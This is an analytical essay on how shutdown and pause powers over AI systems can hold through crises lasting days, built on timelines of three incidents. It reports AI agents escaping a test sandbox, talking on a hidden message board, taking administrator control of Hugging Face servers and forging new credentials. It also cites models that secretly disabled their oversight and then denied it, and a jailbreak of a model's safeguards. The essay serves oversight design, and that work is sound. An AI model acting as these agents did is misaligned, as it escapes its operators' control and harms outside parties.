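# Designing AI shutdown and pause authorities that hold through a crisis lasting days

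## What a shutdown authority is and how a crisis lasting days can defeat it

A shutdown authority is the recognised power of a person or body to order that an AI model or its training be stopped. Any stop made under such an order is a halt, and some halts are indefinite. A pause is a halt that is meant to be temporary and preserves the model and its data.

Developers, the companies that build the models, have this power over their own systems in some form. Governments mostly lack it or have to rely on laws written for other purposes. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examined forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. The US government used export controls to force the developer Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026. The following month, AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into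 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and Hugging Face's own security team stopped them. Some governments do now include AI in their emergency planning. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents beside earthquakes and epidemics (*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, 2025).

Perez argues that a "kill switch", the term journalists and legislators usually use, is only a device, and that the hard part is settling who may use it, on what evidence, and whose knowledge counts. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes technical control, which means that someone could stop the system, from institutional control, which means that identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to do so. A crisis lasting several days mostly threatens institutional control.

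### What an order can stop

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model to produce answers or actions, which is called inference. Training is the earlier process that sets the weights. During training, the developer regularly saves copies of the partly trained model, called checkpoints, from which training can resume.

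A training run is the easiest AI activity to halt. The developer stops the computers and loses the work done since the last checkpoint, but no customers depend on the model yet. However, a checkpoint from late in the run may already be a capable model, and an order that covers only training leaves people free to run it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) therefore treats restrictions on training, inference and post-training (further training of an existing model) as separate capacities. It notes that controls on training matter much less once a dangerous model exists.

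A public model is one that outsiders use, normally by sending requests to the developer's computers. The developer can limit its use without shutting it down. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists blocking particular users, capping the number of requests, removing features and forbidding certain uses, as well as full shutdown, which ranges from taking the model off the market to destroying it. These measures depend on the developer controlling access, so they are largely unenforceable if it has published the weights or a thief has copied them.

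Withdrawing a model from the public does not stop the developer's staff from using it, and that internal use can itself be dangerous. The loss-of-control scenario in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) centers on a model that a company runs internally to speed up its AI research.

AI agents are models connected to tools, such as browsers, code and payment accounts, that let them take actions. Perez separates the model, which only makes requests, from the conventional software that carries out those requests and holds the passwords. Revoking a password or cutting a connection in that software can therefore halt an agent whatever the model outputs. The halt may still be incomplete, because agents leave behind scheduled tasks and instructions already sent, and an agent stopped in one place may still be running in another.

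### Who may hold the power

The developer's staff or board know the most and can act fastest, but they also bear the losses from stopping. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose testing them by identifying the person who can stop the system, rather than only recommend a stop or ask for a delay. A cloud provider, which rents out the computers that many models run on, can cut off a customer without the customer's help, but only on its own machines and often without knowing what the model is doing. A government department can act for the public and against a developer's wishes if the law allows it. *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) reports a July 2026 proposal to give the US Department of Homeland Security that power. A court can compel a party that refuses to comply, but only after someone brings it a case and evidence.

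Perez concludes that, for agents, each of these holders can stop part of the system, but none has the ability or the legal authority to stop all of it. So a designer usually has to build an arrangement among several holders.

### The response chain

Published frameworks divide the work of stopping an AI system differently. O'Brien and colleagues use four phases borrowed from cybersecurity, while *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) covers detection through containment to recovery. Dividing the work more finely, into nine steps, helps here because things tend to go wrong when one group of people hands over to another.

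1. Detect. Somebody notices that a model is causing serious harm or could. This needs monitoring, and a person who can tell a warning from noise. OpenAI engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026, Rosenbacke and colleagues recount, and did not understand its significance until an audit in July.
2. Report. The news reaches someone who can act on it. This needs a known recipient and protection for the person reporting. It may also need a reporting clock, the time a developer has to tell an authority about an incident.
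3. Decide. The holder of the power compares the evidence with a trigger, the condition that permits a halt or automatically causes one. If several people must agree, they need a quorum, the number whose agreement makes the order valid. If the holder is missing, somebody needs to take over, either through an order of succession (a list of replacements fixed in advance) or through a delegation, a written grant that lets one official use another's power.
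4. Order. The decision becomes an instruction that names the model, the uses to stop and the deadline, in a form the recipient will accept as genuine and binding. A provisional order takes effect at once on preliminary evidence and lapses unless someone confirms it.
5. Carry out. Engineers with the right access stop the system. They need to be on duty, and they need a safe sequence. Perez's comparison is a chemical plant, where an abrupt stop can cause the very release that the operators wanted to prevent. Customers in critical services need something to fall back on.
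6. Verify. Someone checks that the model has in fact stopped, including spare copies and the agents' leftover tasks. This needs access to the developer's systems and some independence from the people who carried out the order.
7. Hold. The halt stays in force against requests for exemptions, commercial pressure and workarounds. This needs relief staff, and in a bad case devolution, the transfer of an organisation's essential functions to another team and place.
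8. Review. Somebody asks whether the reasons for the halt still stand. This needs fresh evidence and a body with the power to confirm, narrow or lift the order.
9. Restart. The system returns, preferably in stages, once it meets the restart criteria, the stated conditions under which the halt ends.

### How delays and failures add up

Suppose, for illustration, that detection takes 12 hours, the report 6, the decision 24, writing and delivering the order 3, carrying it out 9, and verifying it 12. Even though nobody has been especially slow, 66 hours (nearly three days) pass before anyone can say with confidence that the model has stopped. The process takes longer if the official deciding sends the report back with questions, because the reporting and decision steps must then be repeated.

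The chance of success shrinks in a similar way. If each step has some probability of working, given that the earlier ones worked, the probability that the whole chain works is the product of all nine. At 95% each:

0.95 × 0.95 × … × 0.95 (nine times) = 0.95⁹ ≈ 0.63

So a chain of nine steps that each look reliable fails more than one time in three. For the chain to succeed 90% of the time, each step would have to work about 98.8% of the time. Adding backups is an easier way to reach 90%. If each step has two independent routes that are each 95% reliable, the step fails only when both routes do, or 0.25% of the time, and the chain succeeds about 98% of the time.

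The assumption that the steps fail independently is the weak part of that calculation. The chain works 95% of the time if all nine steps depend on the same thing and fail together, but only 55% of the time if their failures never coincide. Shared causes of failure therefore make the simple chain more reliable, but they make backups much less useful, because two deputies on the same aeroplane provide no more cover than one.

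### Why days are the hard case

When a crisis lasts seconds, no person can decide in time, so the sensible tool is a circuit breaker, a rule that automatically stops an activity when a measured quantity crosses a set limit. A crisis that lasts months leaves time for notice, hearings and appeals. Perez finds that existing institutions can stop a system once its harm is visible, but are much weaker against catastrophic harms that unfold before a court or agency can build a record.

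A crisis lasting days gives people time to decide, so the decision falls to them, but it also gives them time to make mistakes that a machine or a tribunal would not. Five days is fifteen eight-hour shifts. If one named person holds the authority, that person will be asleep for about a third of that time, and tired or travelling for some of the rest. A crisis can also begin outside office hours. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the June 2026 order reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. Colleagues who agreed at first may disagree two days later. The people who gave the order may lose their positions within the week, as most of OpenAI's board did in November 2023 after dismissing the chief executive, Sam Altman.

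The evidence also changes over time. Perez notes that the first public account of the Hugging Face break-in described a single system that had strayed, but about a month later investigators were describing some 1,200 agents, 700 of which had joined the attack. An official who acted on the first account would have had the facts wrong and might have stopped too few systems.

Meanwhile, the pressure to resume grows. In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues pointed out that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its model Galactica after three days, before many other products depended on either. They worried that companies would hesitate more once models were built into many customers' applications, because a shutdown would break those applications and send customers to competitors. Perez estimates that the service Anthropic withdrew in June 2026 had hundreds of millions of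 users.

The authority has to maintain a halt every day. If it has a 95% chance of resisting the pressure each day, its chance of resisting for all five days is 77%. That alone lowers the chance that all nine steps succeed from 63% to about 51%.

### Five ways the authority can fail

A shutdown authority can fail because the person who holds it has not heard of the danger, or has heard of it but cannot judge it. Chatham House, the London policy institute, observes that private companies control most of the information about what AI systems can do and how they fail. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says that companies also hold most of the technical expertise. Employees may be worried but not know whom in government to contact, as in the scenario that Wasil and colleagues wrote. The AI system may also make the evidence unreliable. Perez cites tests in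 which models covertly disabled their oversight and then denied it.

*Nobody stops the system.* Perez had two language models from different laboratories independently code some 1,400 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI harms. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but absent, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional authority for informational, economic and social harms, and mostly technical means for physical harms and agents. The 80% is a shaky guide to a crisis at a leading developer, because the collection includes deepfakes, frauds and biased scoring, and may omit dangers that someone stopped early. The split between missing authority and missing means is more useful, because the two need different repairs. Even people who have both may not act. Perez cites aviation research showing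 that pilots abandon only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require it.

*The order cannot be carried out.* This can happen because the weights have leaked, the engineers lack access, or the order depends on a distinction that the system cannot make. Anthropic could not separate foreign nationals from its other users, so an order that covered only foreign nationals halted access for everyone. Agents may also work around a halt, so Perez wants halts to rely on controls that agents cannot reach.

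*Someone reverses it too soon.* Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment before removing the threat leaves everyone facing the same threat again. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a small example at OpenAI. The company wiped a message board that its agents had been using without permission, and within days of restarting the evaluation, the agents had built another.

*Someone uses it wrongly.* An official may misread the evidence or have a political motive, or the person giving the order may be an impostor. In one case that Perez describes, an agent shut itself down and handed over its privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. Opinion on the June 2026 order is divided. The government pointed to a demonstrated way around the models' safeguards, while Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known. CEPA, a transatlantic policy institute,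 argued that the order ended up hurting the people who defend computer networks, and the opinion piece *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* denied that it had improved safety at all.

Guarding against wrongful use tends to make the other failures more likely. Every extra signature or hearing adds hours to the total time and lowers the probability that every step succeeds. Designers have to choose how much of each risk to accept, and it is better to choose before the crisis.

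### Three comparisons and their limits

No country has long experience of halting AI models, so much of the useful evidence comes from other fields. Stock exchanges have used automatic halts, known as circuit breakers, for decades. Rosenbacke and colleagues say these halts are appealing because people write the rule while they are calm, so nobody has to make the decision during a panic. But an exchange controls the means of halting trade and can base the halt on a price, which is public, numerical and constantly updated. There is no comparable measure of AI danger. The traders in a market also don't collectively try to defeat a halt, though some may try to trade before it takes effect. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends circuit breakers for accidental failures, and planned escalation against an AI system that adapts to what its opponents do.

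Continuity-of-government planning prepares a state to keep working when an attack or disaster kills or scatters its leaders. It has well-developed methods for handling a missing decision-maker, including succession lists, delegations and devolution. But it aims to keep functions going, mostly within a government that can command its own staff. An AI halt interrupts something that people want to continue, and the order may have to go from a government to a private company, or to several companies in several countries.

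Medicine offers the closest comparison on evidence, because regulators sometimes withdraw a drug on early, disputed signs of harm while patients still depend on it. But those harms usually appear as cases that doctors can count, and a drug cannot copy itself. Drug regulators also start with trial results and a settled legal power to act. By contrast, when the Commerce Department intervened in June 2026, the public version of the model had been out for three days.

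## How long each step took in three AI crises

Participants in three crises at leading AI developers have published enough dates and times to show how long many of the nine steps took. The crises are the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023, the US Commerce Department's order on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, and the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

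Only the June case involved a government halting a model. The 2023 crisis was about a person rather than a model, but it is the clearest example of a board using its strongest power against the management of a leading developer. A board that wanted to halt a model over management's objections might have to use the same power. Most of the dates below come from the parties themselves, who all had reasons to present their conduct favorably.

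### OpenAI's board, 17 to 22 November 2023

In 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI's business. Investors had no vote on it, including Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars and supplied the computers OpenAI relied on. On Friday 17 November, four of the board's six members dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive and a fellow board member, and removed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as chair. They told Altman at about noon in California and announced the decision within the hour, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft learned of it only minutes before the public did.

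The board had given its order and carried it out in an afternoon, but it could not make the decision hold. Its first interim chief executive, Mira Murati, spent her two days in the job pushing for Altman and Brockman to return, as *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* recounts. On 19 November the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, who threatened to resign unless it produced evidence of wrongdoing by Altman.

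On Monday 20 November, Microsoft said it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research team. The same day, OpenAI's staff threatened in an open letter to follow them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed, including the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier. According to the letter, Microsoft had promised a job to everyone who wanted one. Investors were also pressing for Altman's return. Late on 21 November, California time, a little over four days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced that he would come back under a new board. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept a seat.

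No court or regulator overruled the board. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the episode and concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, according to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024. The directors lost because the company depended on staff who could leave together for an employer with the money and computers to continue the same work. A board that halts a model could face the same problem, because it needs engineers to carry out the halt, and if they disagree with it, a rival may hire them to resume the project.

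It is less clear how much support the directors would have had if they had explained themselves. WilmerHale found that they had acted quickly, without a full inquiry or warning to the main people affected, and that worries about product safety had not prompted the decision. The staff also had money at stake, because many were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The crisis is therefore good evidence that legal authority is not enough by itself, but poor evidence of how staff would respond to a halt over a danger they could see for themselves.

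### The Commerce Department's order, 12 to 30 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards that limited its help with cyberattacks, among other things. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents computers to it, found a way to bypass those safeguards (a jailbreak), and its warning reached the government. The date of the warning is unknown.

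On the morning of Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 pm Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", which the caller did not explain. In later calls, Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was simple and that other available models could achieve the same results. Fortune (2026) reports that officials were not persuaded. Both models were still running when the deadline passed at 2:30 pm.

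The formal letter followed at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), which gives a more exact time than the press reports. The letter used export-control law to bar foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic removed access for everyone, and users had lost Fable 5 by about 10 pm, less than five hours after the letter. The earlier telephone demand had produced nothing in more than four hours. Anthropic complied with the letter even though it publicly objected that the process was neither fair nor transparent.

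#### The dispute over the jailbreak

David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, gave the administration's account on Saturday 13 June. According to Tom's Hardware, he said that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak. He said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Amodei had declined to do either. Rozenshtein records that Sacks also said the bypass made possible the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that the government had acted reluctantly.

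Anthropic described the same finding as minor. It said that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the technique essentially amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. In the demonstration the company reviewed, the model had found a few simple, known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any bypass. Anthropic added that testers, including the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute, had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and that none had found a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. The company argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release a new model.

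The two sides agreed that someone had bypassed a safeguard, but disagreed about how much harm the bypass made possible and how much it added to what people could already do with other models. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, saw a copy of Amazon's findings. She wrote on her blog that they concerned prompts for defensive security work, not mass exploitation of the model, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Other people familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios that the jailbreak let Fable 5 write "proofs of concept", working demonstrations that a flaw is real. Defenders use these to understand and repair flaws, but attackers can use them too. Moussouris's account supports Anthropic's description of what Amazon did, but does not settle what a hostile user could have achieved with the same bypass.

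The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said that officials also suspected a China-linked group of having used Anthropic's Mythos model. The White House told Axios that it had first threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that an organisation abroad with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos (*They screwed us*, Axios, 2026). If that concern contributed to the order, the government had been considering a halt since about the end of May, before the launch, and patching the jailbreak would have removed only part of its case.

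#### How the order ended

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, IAPP reports. The government first relaxed the order on 26 June, two weeks after issuing it, by letting the company provide Mythos 5 to selected organisations. On 30 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic that neither model needed an export licence any longer. Anthropic said the same day that it would begin restoring access on 1 July, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

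Sources differ on how long the export controls lasted. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) gives 18 days, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* gives 19. The controls lasted 18 days, from 12 to 30 June, or 19 counting both the first and last days. Customers were without the models slightly longer, because access did not begin to return until 1 July.

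The models came back with conditions:

- Fable 5 would hand some routine tasks, including some coding and debugging, to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to RANE (2026).
- Anthropic would work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a shared scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. Quartz (2026) lists its four measures: how much ability the jailbreak adds, how broad that ability is, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon, and how easily someone could discover the jailbreak.
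- Security researchers would get a formal route for reporting possible jailbreaks.
- Selected government partners would get earlier access to future models that were significantly more capable.

The severity scale addresses the question that divided the two sides on 12 June. With an agreed scale, they could have argued about how to score Amazon's finding instead of negotiating what counted as serious while the models were already offline. Not having one may be part of the reason the talks took so long.

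### The break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026

Most of this timeline comes from two investigations published on 26 August 2026. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, and the independent evaluator METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* with help from the safety group Redwood Research.

OpenAI was running a test that measures how well AI agents can exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities. It ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated environments that were supposed to have no open internet access. Most of the agents in the attack used an experimental model that OpenAI had never intended to release. The agents escaped through an internal server that let them download software, and they also used that server to leave messages for one another.

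#### The early signs

OpenAI reports that its staff noticed unauthorised traffic in late May, which included agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to the test and found that agents were using the server as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that there was no need to stop the test.

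The agents' traffic crashed the server on 4 July. The next day, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it, and the responders took it offline. Even then, about 40 days after the first sighting, the leaders of incident response did not know that the message board existed or understand why communication between agents mattered. OpenAI repaired the flaws it had found and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had found another way onto the internet and set up a new message board.

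#### The attack

METR dates the attack itself to Saturday 11 July. At about 04:40 UTC, an agent found a way to make one of Hugging Face's servers return private data. OpenAI says the agents went from running commands on one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of Hugging Face's computers in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face's own timeline begins earlier, at 02:28 UTC on 9 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), and includes the agents' escape from OpenAI's test and their preparations on another company's computers. Both dates are reasonable, but 11 July is better for judging how fast Hugging Face responded, because it could not have noticed much before then.

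Hugging Face noticed the intrusion with an AI system that sorts real security warnings from routine noise, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The hour of detection is unknown. noze adds that several of Hugging Face's security tools had picked up signs of the attack, but nobody had connected them while it was under way. The security team cut off the agents' access on Monday 13 July, and the last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC, about 58 hours after the first successful theft of data. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

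A large share of the agents had already stopped running by then, all at the same moment, at around 01:30 UTC on 12 July. They included all eleven that METR's analysis had identified as the most important coordinators. METR thinks some outside process killed them, because it saw no sign that so many were about to run out of their computing budgets together, but it does not know what the process was. Hugging Face therefore faced a much smaller group for the last day and a half. Its lockout worked, but nobody can say how well it would have worked against all of the agents.

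#### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents had carried it out. OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data.

On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its systems. The agents had moved on to attacking the company's research computers, in a separate operation from the break-in. OpenAI began stopping the tests. Its investigators found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files and on 20 July asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of them because the attacker had used them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. Nine days had passed since the attack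 began. OpenAI told the public on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

Stopping the experimental model took longer. By 23 July, OpenAI had locked away the weights, and staff had reported that all work using the model's family was shut down. But OpenAI says it did not stop all training and inference on the main model and its derivatives until 25 July. On 29 July it shut down one more checkpoint from the same family, which it had missed because the checkpoint was rarely used. An official who took the 23 July report as proof of a complete halt would have been wrong for six days, even though nobody at the company was trying to keep the model running.

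#### How reliable the dates are

METR's account is independent, but it covers only part of the crisis. Three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and concentrated on 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could remove confidential details before publication, although METR said the removals had not affected its important conclusions except where noted. The investigators relied on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long records. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the attackers, and METR caught the agents making errors.

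OpenAI's response to the break-in was outside METR's scope, so the dates from 19 July onwards come mainly from OpenAI's own account. The exception is the exchange on 20 July, in which Hugging Face also took part. OpenAI included embarrassing details, such as the 27 June decision not to stop the test, and acknowledged that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. These admissions make its account more believable but do not show that it is complete.

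### The three crises compared

The table separates Hugging Face's response from OpenAI's because Hugging Face had to remove intruders from its computers, while OpenAI had to halt its own tests and then its own model.

| Step | OpenAI's board, 2023 | Commerce order, June 2026 | Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, but under 58 hours | 11 days, from renewed internet access to the alert of 19 July |
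| Report | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | About 40 days or more for the May sighting to reach response leaders |
| Decide | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | About a day or less after the alert of 19 July |
| Order | Under 1 hour, from telling Altman to the announcement | 4 hours 21 minutes, from telephone demand to letter | Unknown | Unknown |
| Carry out | Same day | About 4 hours 40 minutes | Unknown; complete on 13 July | 3 to 5 days for the model |
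| Verify | Not applicable | Unknown | 3 days or less | 4 to 6 more days, until the last checkpoint |
| Hold | Just over 4 days, then reversed | 18 days | Unknown | At least 32 days for the model |
| Review | About 3½ months | 14 days to partial release, 18 to full | 14 days to a detailed timeline | 37 days to the technical report |
| Restart | Not applicable | 1 day | Not applicable | 2 days after the first halt; none reported for the model by 26 August |

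Of the steps in the board crisis that can be timed, the review took the longest. It ended more than three months after the staff had settled the outcome, so its finding that the directors had acted within their powers came too late to help them.

The review was also the slowest step in the Commerce case. Fable 5 was withdrawn nine hours after the telephone ultimatum, but the government and Anthropic took 18 days to agree on the models' full return, almost fifty times as long. At Hugging Face, detection was probably the slowest part of stopping the attack, because nobody connected the warning signs over a weekend, but the missing hour makes this uncertain.

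OpenAI's slowest step was reporting, which faster shutdown tools would not have sped up. Staff saw the agents' behaviour in May and again in June, but the people who could have treated it as a serious incident still did not know about it in July.

Most of the unknown entries are in the first three steps. Companies can find the minute of a break-in or a server crash in their logs, and a letter arrives at a definite time. But there is a record of when a worried employee told a manager, or when an official decided, only if somebody wrote it down.

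## Choosing what the order stops and making sure it can be stopped

In June 2026 Anthropic cut off hundreds of millions of people's access to a model in under five hours, but in July OpenAI took days to stop a model that only a small number of its own staff used. Much of the difference is that a public service has a few known access points, which the developer can close, while a research model may be running in many experiments at once, including in versions that somebody copied and trained further. An order therefore has to name its target, and before the crisis engineers have to build the means of stopping that target.

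### What it takes to stop each target

If a training run saves a checkpoint every hour, engineers who stop it at once lose at most an hour of work, which is about 0.14% of a 30-day run. If they can wait a few minutes to save one more checkpoint, they lose almost nothing. The delay is a bigger loss, because a five-day pause puts the run five days behind while expensive computers sit idle or do something less useful.

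Training itself can be dangerous. In reinforcement learning, a model earns rewards for succeeding at tasks, and it may run code and use tools while attempting them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the first note on its agents' message board appeared during a training run in May. An order that covered only testing and public use would not have applied to that run.

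OpenAI later paused training on a larger scale, as it describes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, it suspended reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. It also stopped inference in its research clusters wherever a frontier model could run code or use tools that reached the internet, then decided job by job what could safely resume. Its largest planned run was still on hold in late August.

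The developer stops public inference by refusing requests at its own servers. Anthropic posted notice of the June suspension at 00:50 on 13 June, according to the copy in IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). IsDown, an outage tracker, appears to use Coordinated Universal Time, which would put the notice three and a half hours after the government's letter. This kind of halt leaves the weights intact, along with anything the model has already produced, including attack code in users' hands.

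Internal use of a model has no single access point that can be shut off. Anthropic said the June order covered its foreign employees as well as foreign customers, but did not bar American staff from using the models. If the danger comes from the model's own behaviour, the order has to name internal use, and the developer has to find every job that runs the model or a version derived from it. In late August OpenAI was still building a company-wide tool to find and halt tests by type of job, agent or task. In July it had used a cruder method, making the test that led to the break-in fail whenever anyone tried to launch it. This method prevents new runs without the developer having to find everyone who might start one.

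Agents leave more behind than other targets do. On 20 July OpenAI's responders terminated six groups of programs that its agents had started, disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts they had created. The day before, agents from a different model had found key material that earlier agents left in storage and used it to forge new administrator access. Responders therefore need to terminate running agents, stop new ones from starting, and replace passwords and keys at the same time, because a new agent can otherwise use what earlier ones left to continue their work.

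Stored weights do nothing until someone runs them, so preventing their use means controlling the copies. OpenAI locked away the July model's weights, removed the copies it could find elsewhere and began changing the encryption keys. Deleting weights is rarely sensible in the first days, because investigators may need them and deletion cannot be undone if the alarm was false. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the US House of Representatives, would require developers to preserve weights during a halt. Preserved weights can still be stolen, but deleting the original would not remove any copy already stolen.

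### Where the developer's control ends

Customers could also reach Fable 5 and Mythos 5 through Amazon's Bedrock service. Amazon told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, in a notice timed 36 minutes after Anthropic's and reproduced in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). Amazon cooperated quickly, but Anthropic still depended on another company to complete the halt. Under a safer arrangement, the developer's contract with the cloud provider would require the provider to obey the order, and officials would send the order to both companies at once.

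A developer may be unable to stop a model that a customer has installed on its own computers. In April 2026 Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it could neither see nor shut down its models once the Pentagon had deployed them, as Axios' *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings* (2026) reports. The claim fits how isolated installations work, though Anthropic had a reason to emphasise it because the Pentagon was accusing the company of interfering in military uses. An order covering such installations has to go to whoever operates the computers, which in this case is the government itself.

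Agents can also pick up credentials that their developer did not issue. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents found 14 working credentials for Hugging Face accounts in a public dataset. OpenAI could have stopped its agents from using them, but it could not cancel them. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes Agent Kill Switch, a product sold by Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets an operator halt a single request, session or agent, or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it. That is plausible for credentials the product manages, but not for those the agent found elsewhere. Responders therefore need a list of contacts at outside services who answer at weekends.

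Nobody can recall openly released weights once people have downloaded them. An order can make the publisher take down its own copy and bar large cloud providers from running the model, which helps if the model is too big for ordinary computers. For a system that has spread across personal computers, Barnett and colleagues list shutting down parts of the electrical grid, electromagnetic weapons and widespread cyberattacks as subjects for research, but they are unsure that any of these would work. Each might do more damage than the model. A halt is most useful before publication, so the authority needs the power to stop a planned release as well as a running service.

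### A ladder of measures

Full shutdown is not always the right order. The House bill lists several lesser measures, including slowing a model and moving its users to an earlier version. The table arranges these and others roughly from mildest to most severe.

| Measure | When it suits a fast crisis | When it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the model by capping requests or computing power | Harm grows with the amount of use, and the evidence is still thin | One answer or one agent could do the damage |
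| Block particular users, accounts or credentials | Investigators know who is responsible | The method is public, or new accounts are easy to get |
| Block one capability or remove a tool | The danger is confined to that capability | Users or agents can get round the block |
| Move users to an earlier model | Important services depend on the model, and the older one lacks the dangerous ability | The older model has the same flaw |
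| Suspend the model, keeping the weights | Nobody can establish the limits of the danger within hours | The danger comes from internal use or stolen weights |
| Stop everything, including training, internal use and derived versions, and lock up the weights | The model is acting against its operators, or thieves may reach the weights | The weights are already public |

An official who starts at the top of the table and works down can lose days. If each measure needs its own decision and order, and each takes half a day, users keep access to the model for two and a half days before it is suspended. It would be quicker to issue one order that authorises several measures, with instructions to move to the next if the current one has not worked by a stated hour. Where a halt would do little harm, as with a training run, there is no reason to begin with a milder measure.

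The June case shows why the intermediate restrictions on the ladder need to be prepared in advance. When Fable 5 returned, it passed some coding tasks to an older model. If Anthropic had prepared that restriction before the launch, officials could have considered it on 12 June as an alternative to losing the whole model. They might still have rejected it, because it depends on recognising which requests to pass on, and Amazon had just found a way past a safeguard of that kind. Removing a tool from the software around the model avoids that weakness.

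### How an outsider can check that a model has stopped

An outsider can test a public service in minutes by sending requests from several accounts and countries, and through each partner cloud. If every request fails, public access has probably been shut off. The failures are no evidence that the developer has also cut off its own staff or a favoured customer with private access.

To check internal use, an inspector needs the developer's records of running jobs and a complete list of checkpoints and derived models. Comparing the two might have revealed the checkpoint that OpenAI missed until 29 July. Electricity use and network traffic offer a separate check, because a cluster training a large model uses far more power than an idle one. But if the developer is allowed to keep running other models on the same machines, power readings cannot show which model is using the power, so an order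 to stop every job in a data centre is easier to verify than an order to stop one model.

Inspecting a sample of machines works well only against a large violation. If ten of a developer's 1,000 machines are still running the model, an inspector who examines 100 at random has about a 65% chance of finding at least one of the ten, and examining 300 raises that to about 97%. If only one machine is still running it, the chances fall to 10% and 30%. The inspector also has to arrive without much warning. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises a US bill for allowing "periodic" inspections, because a company that can predict a visit can move the evidence first.

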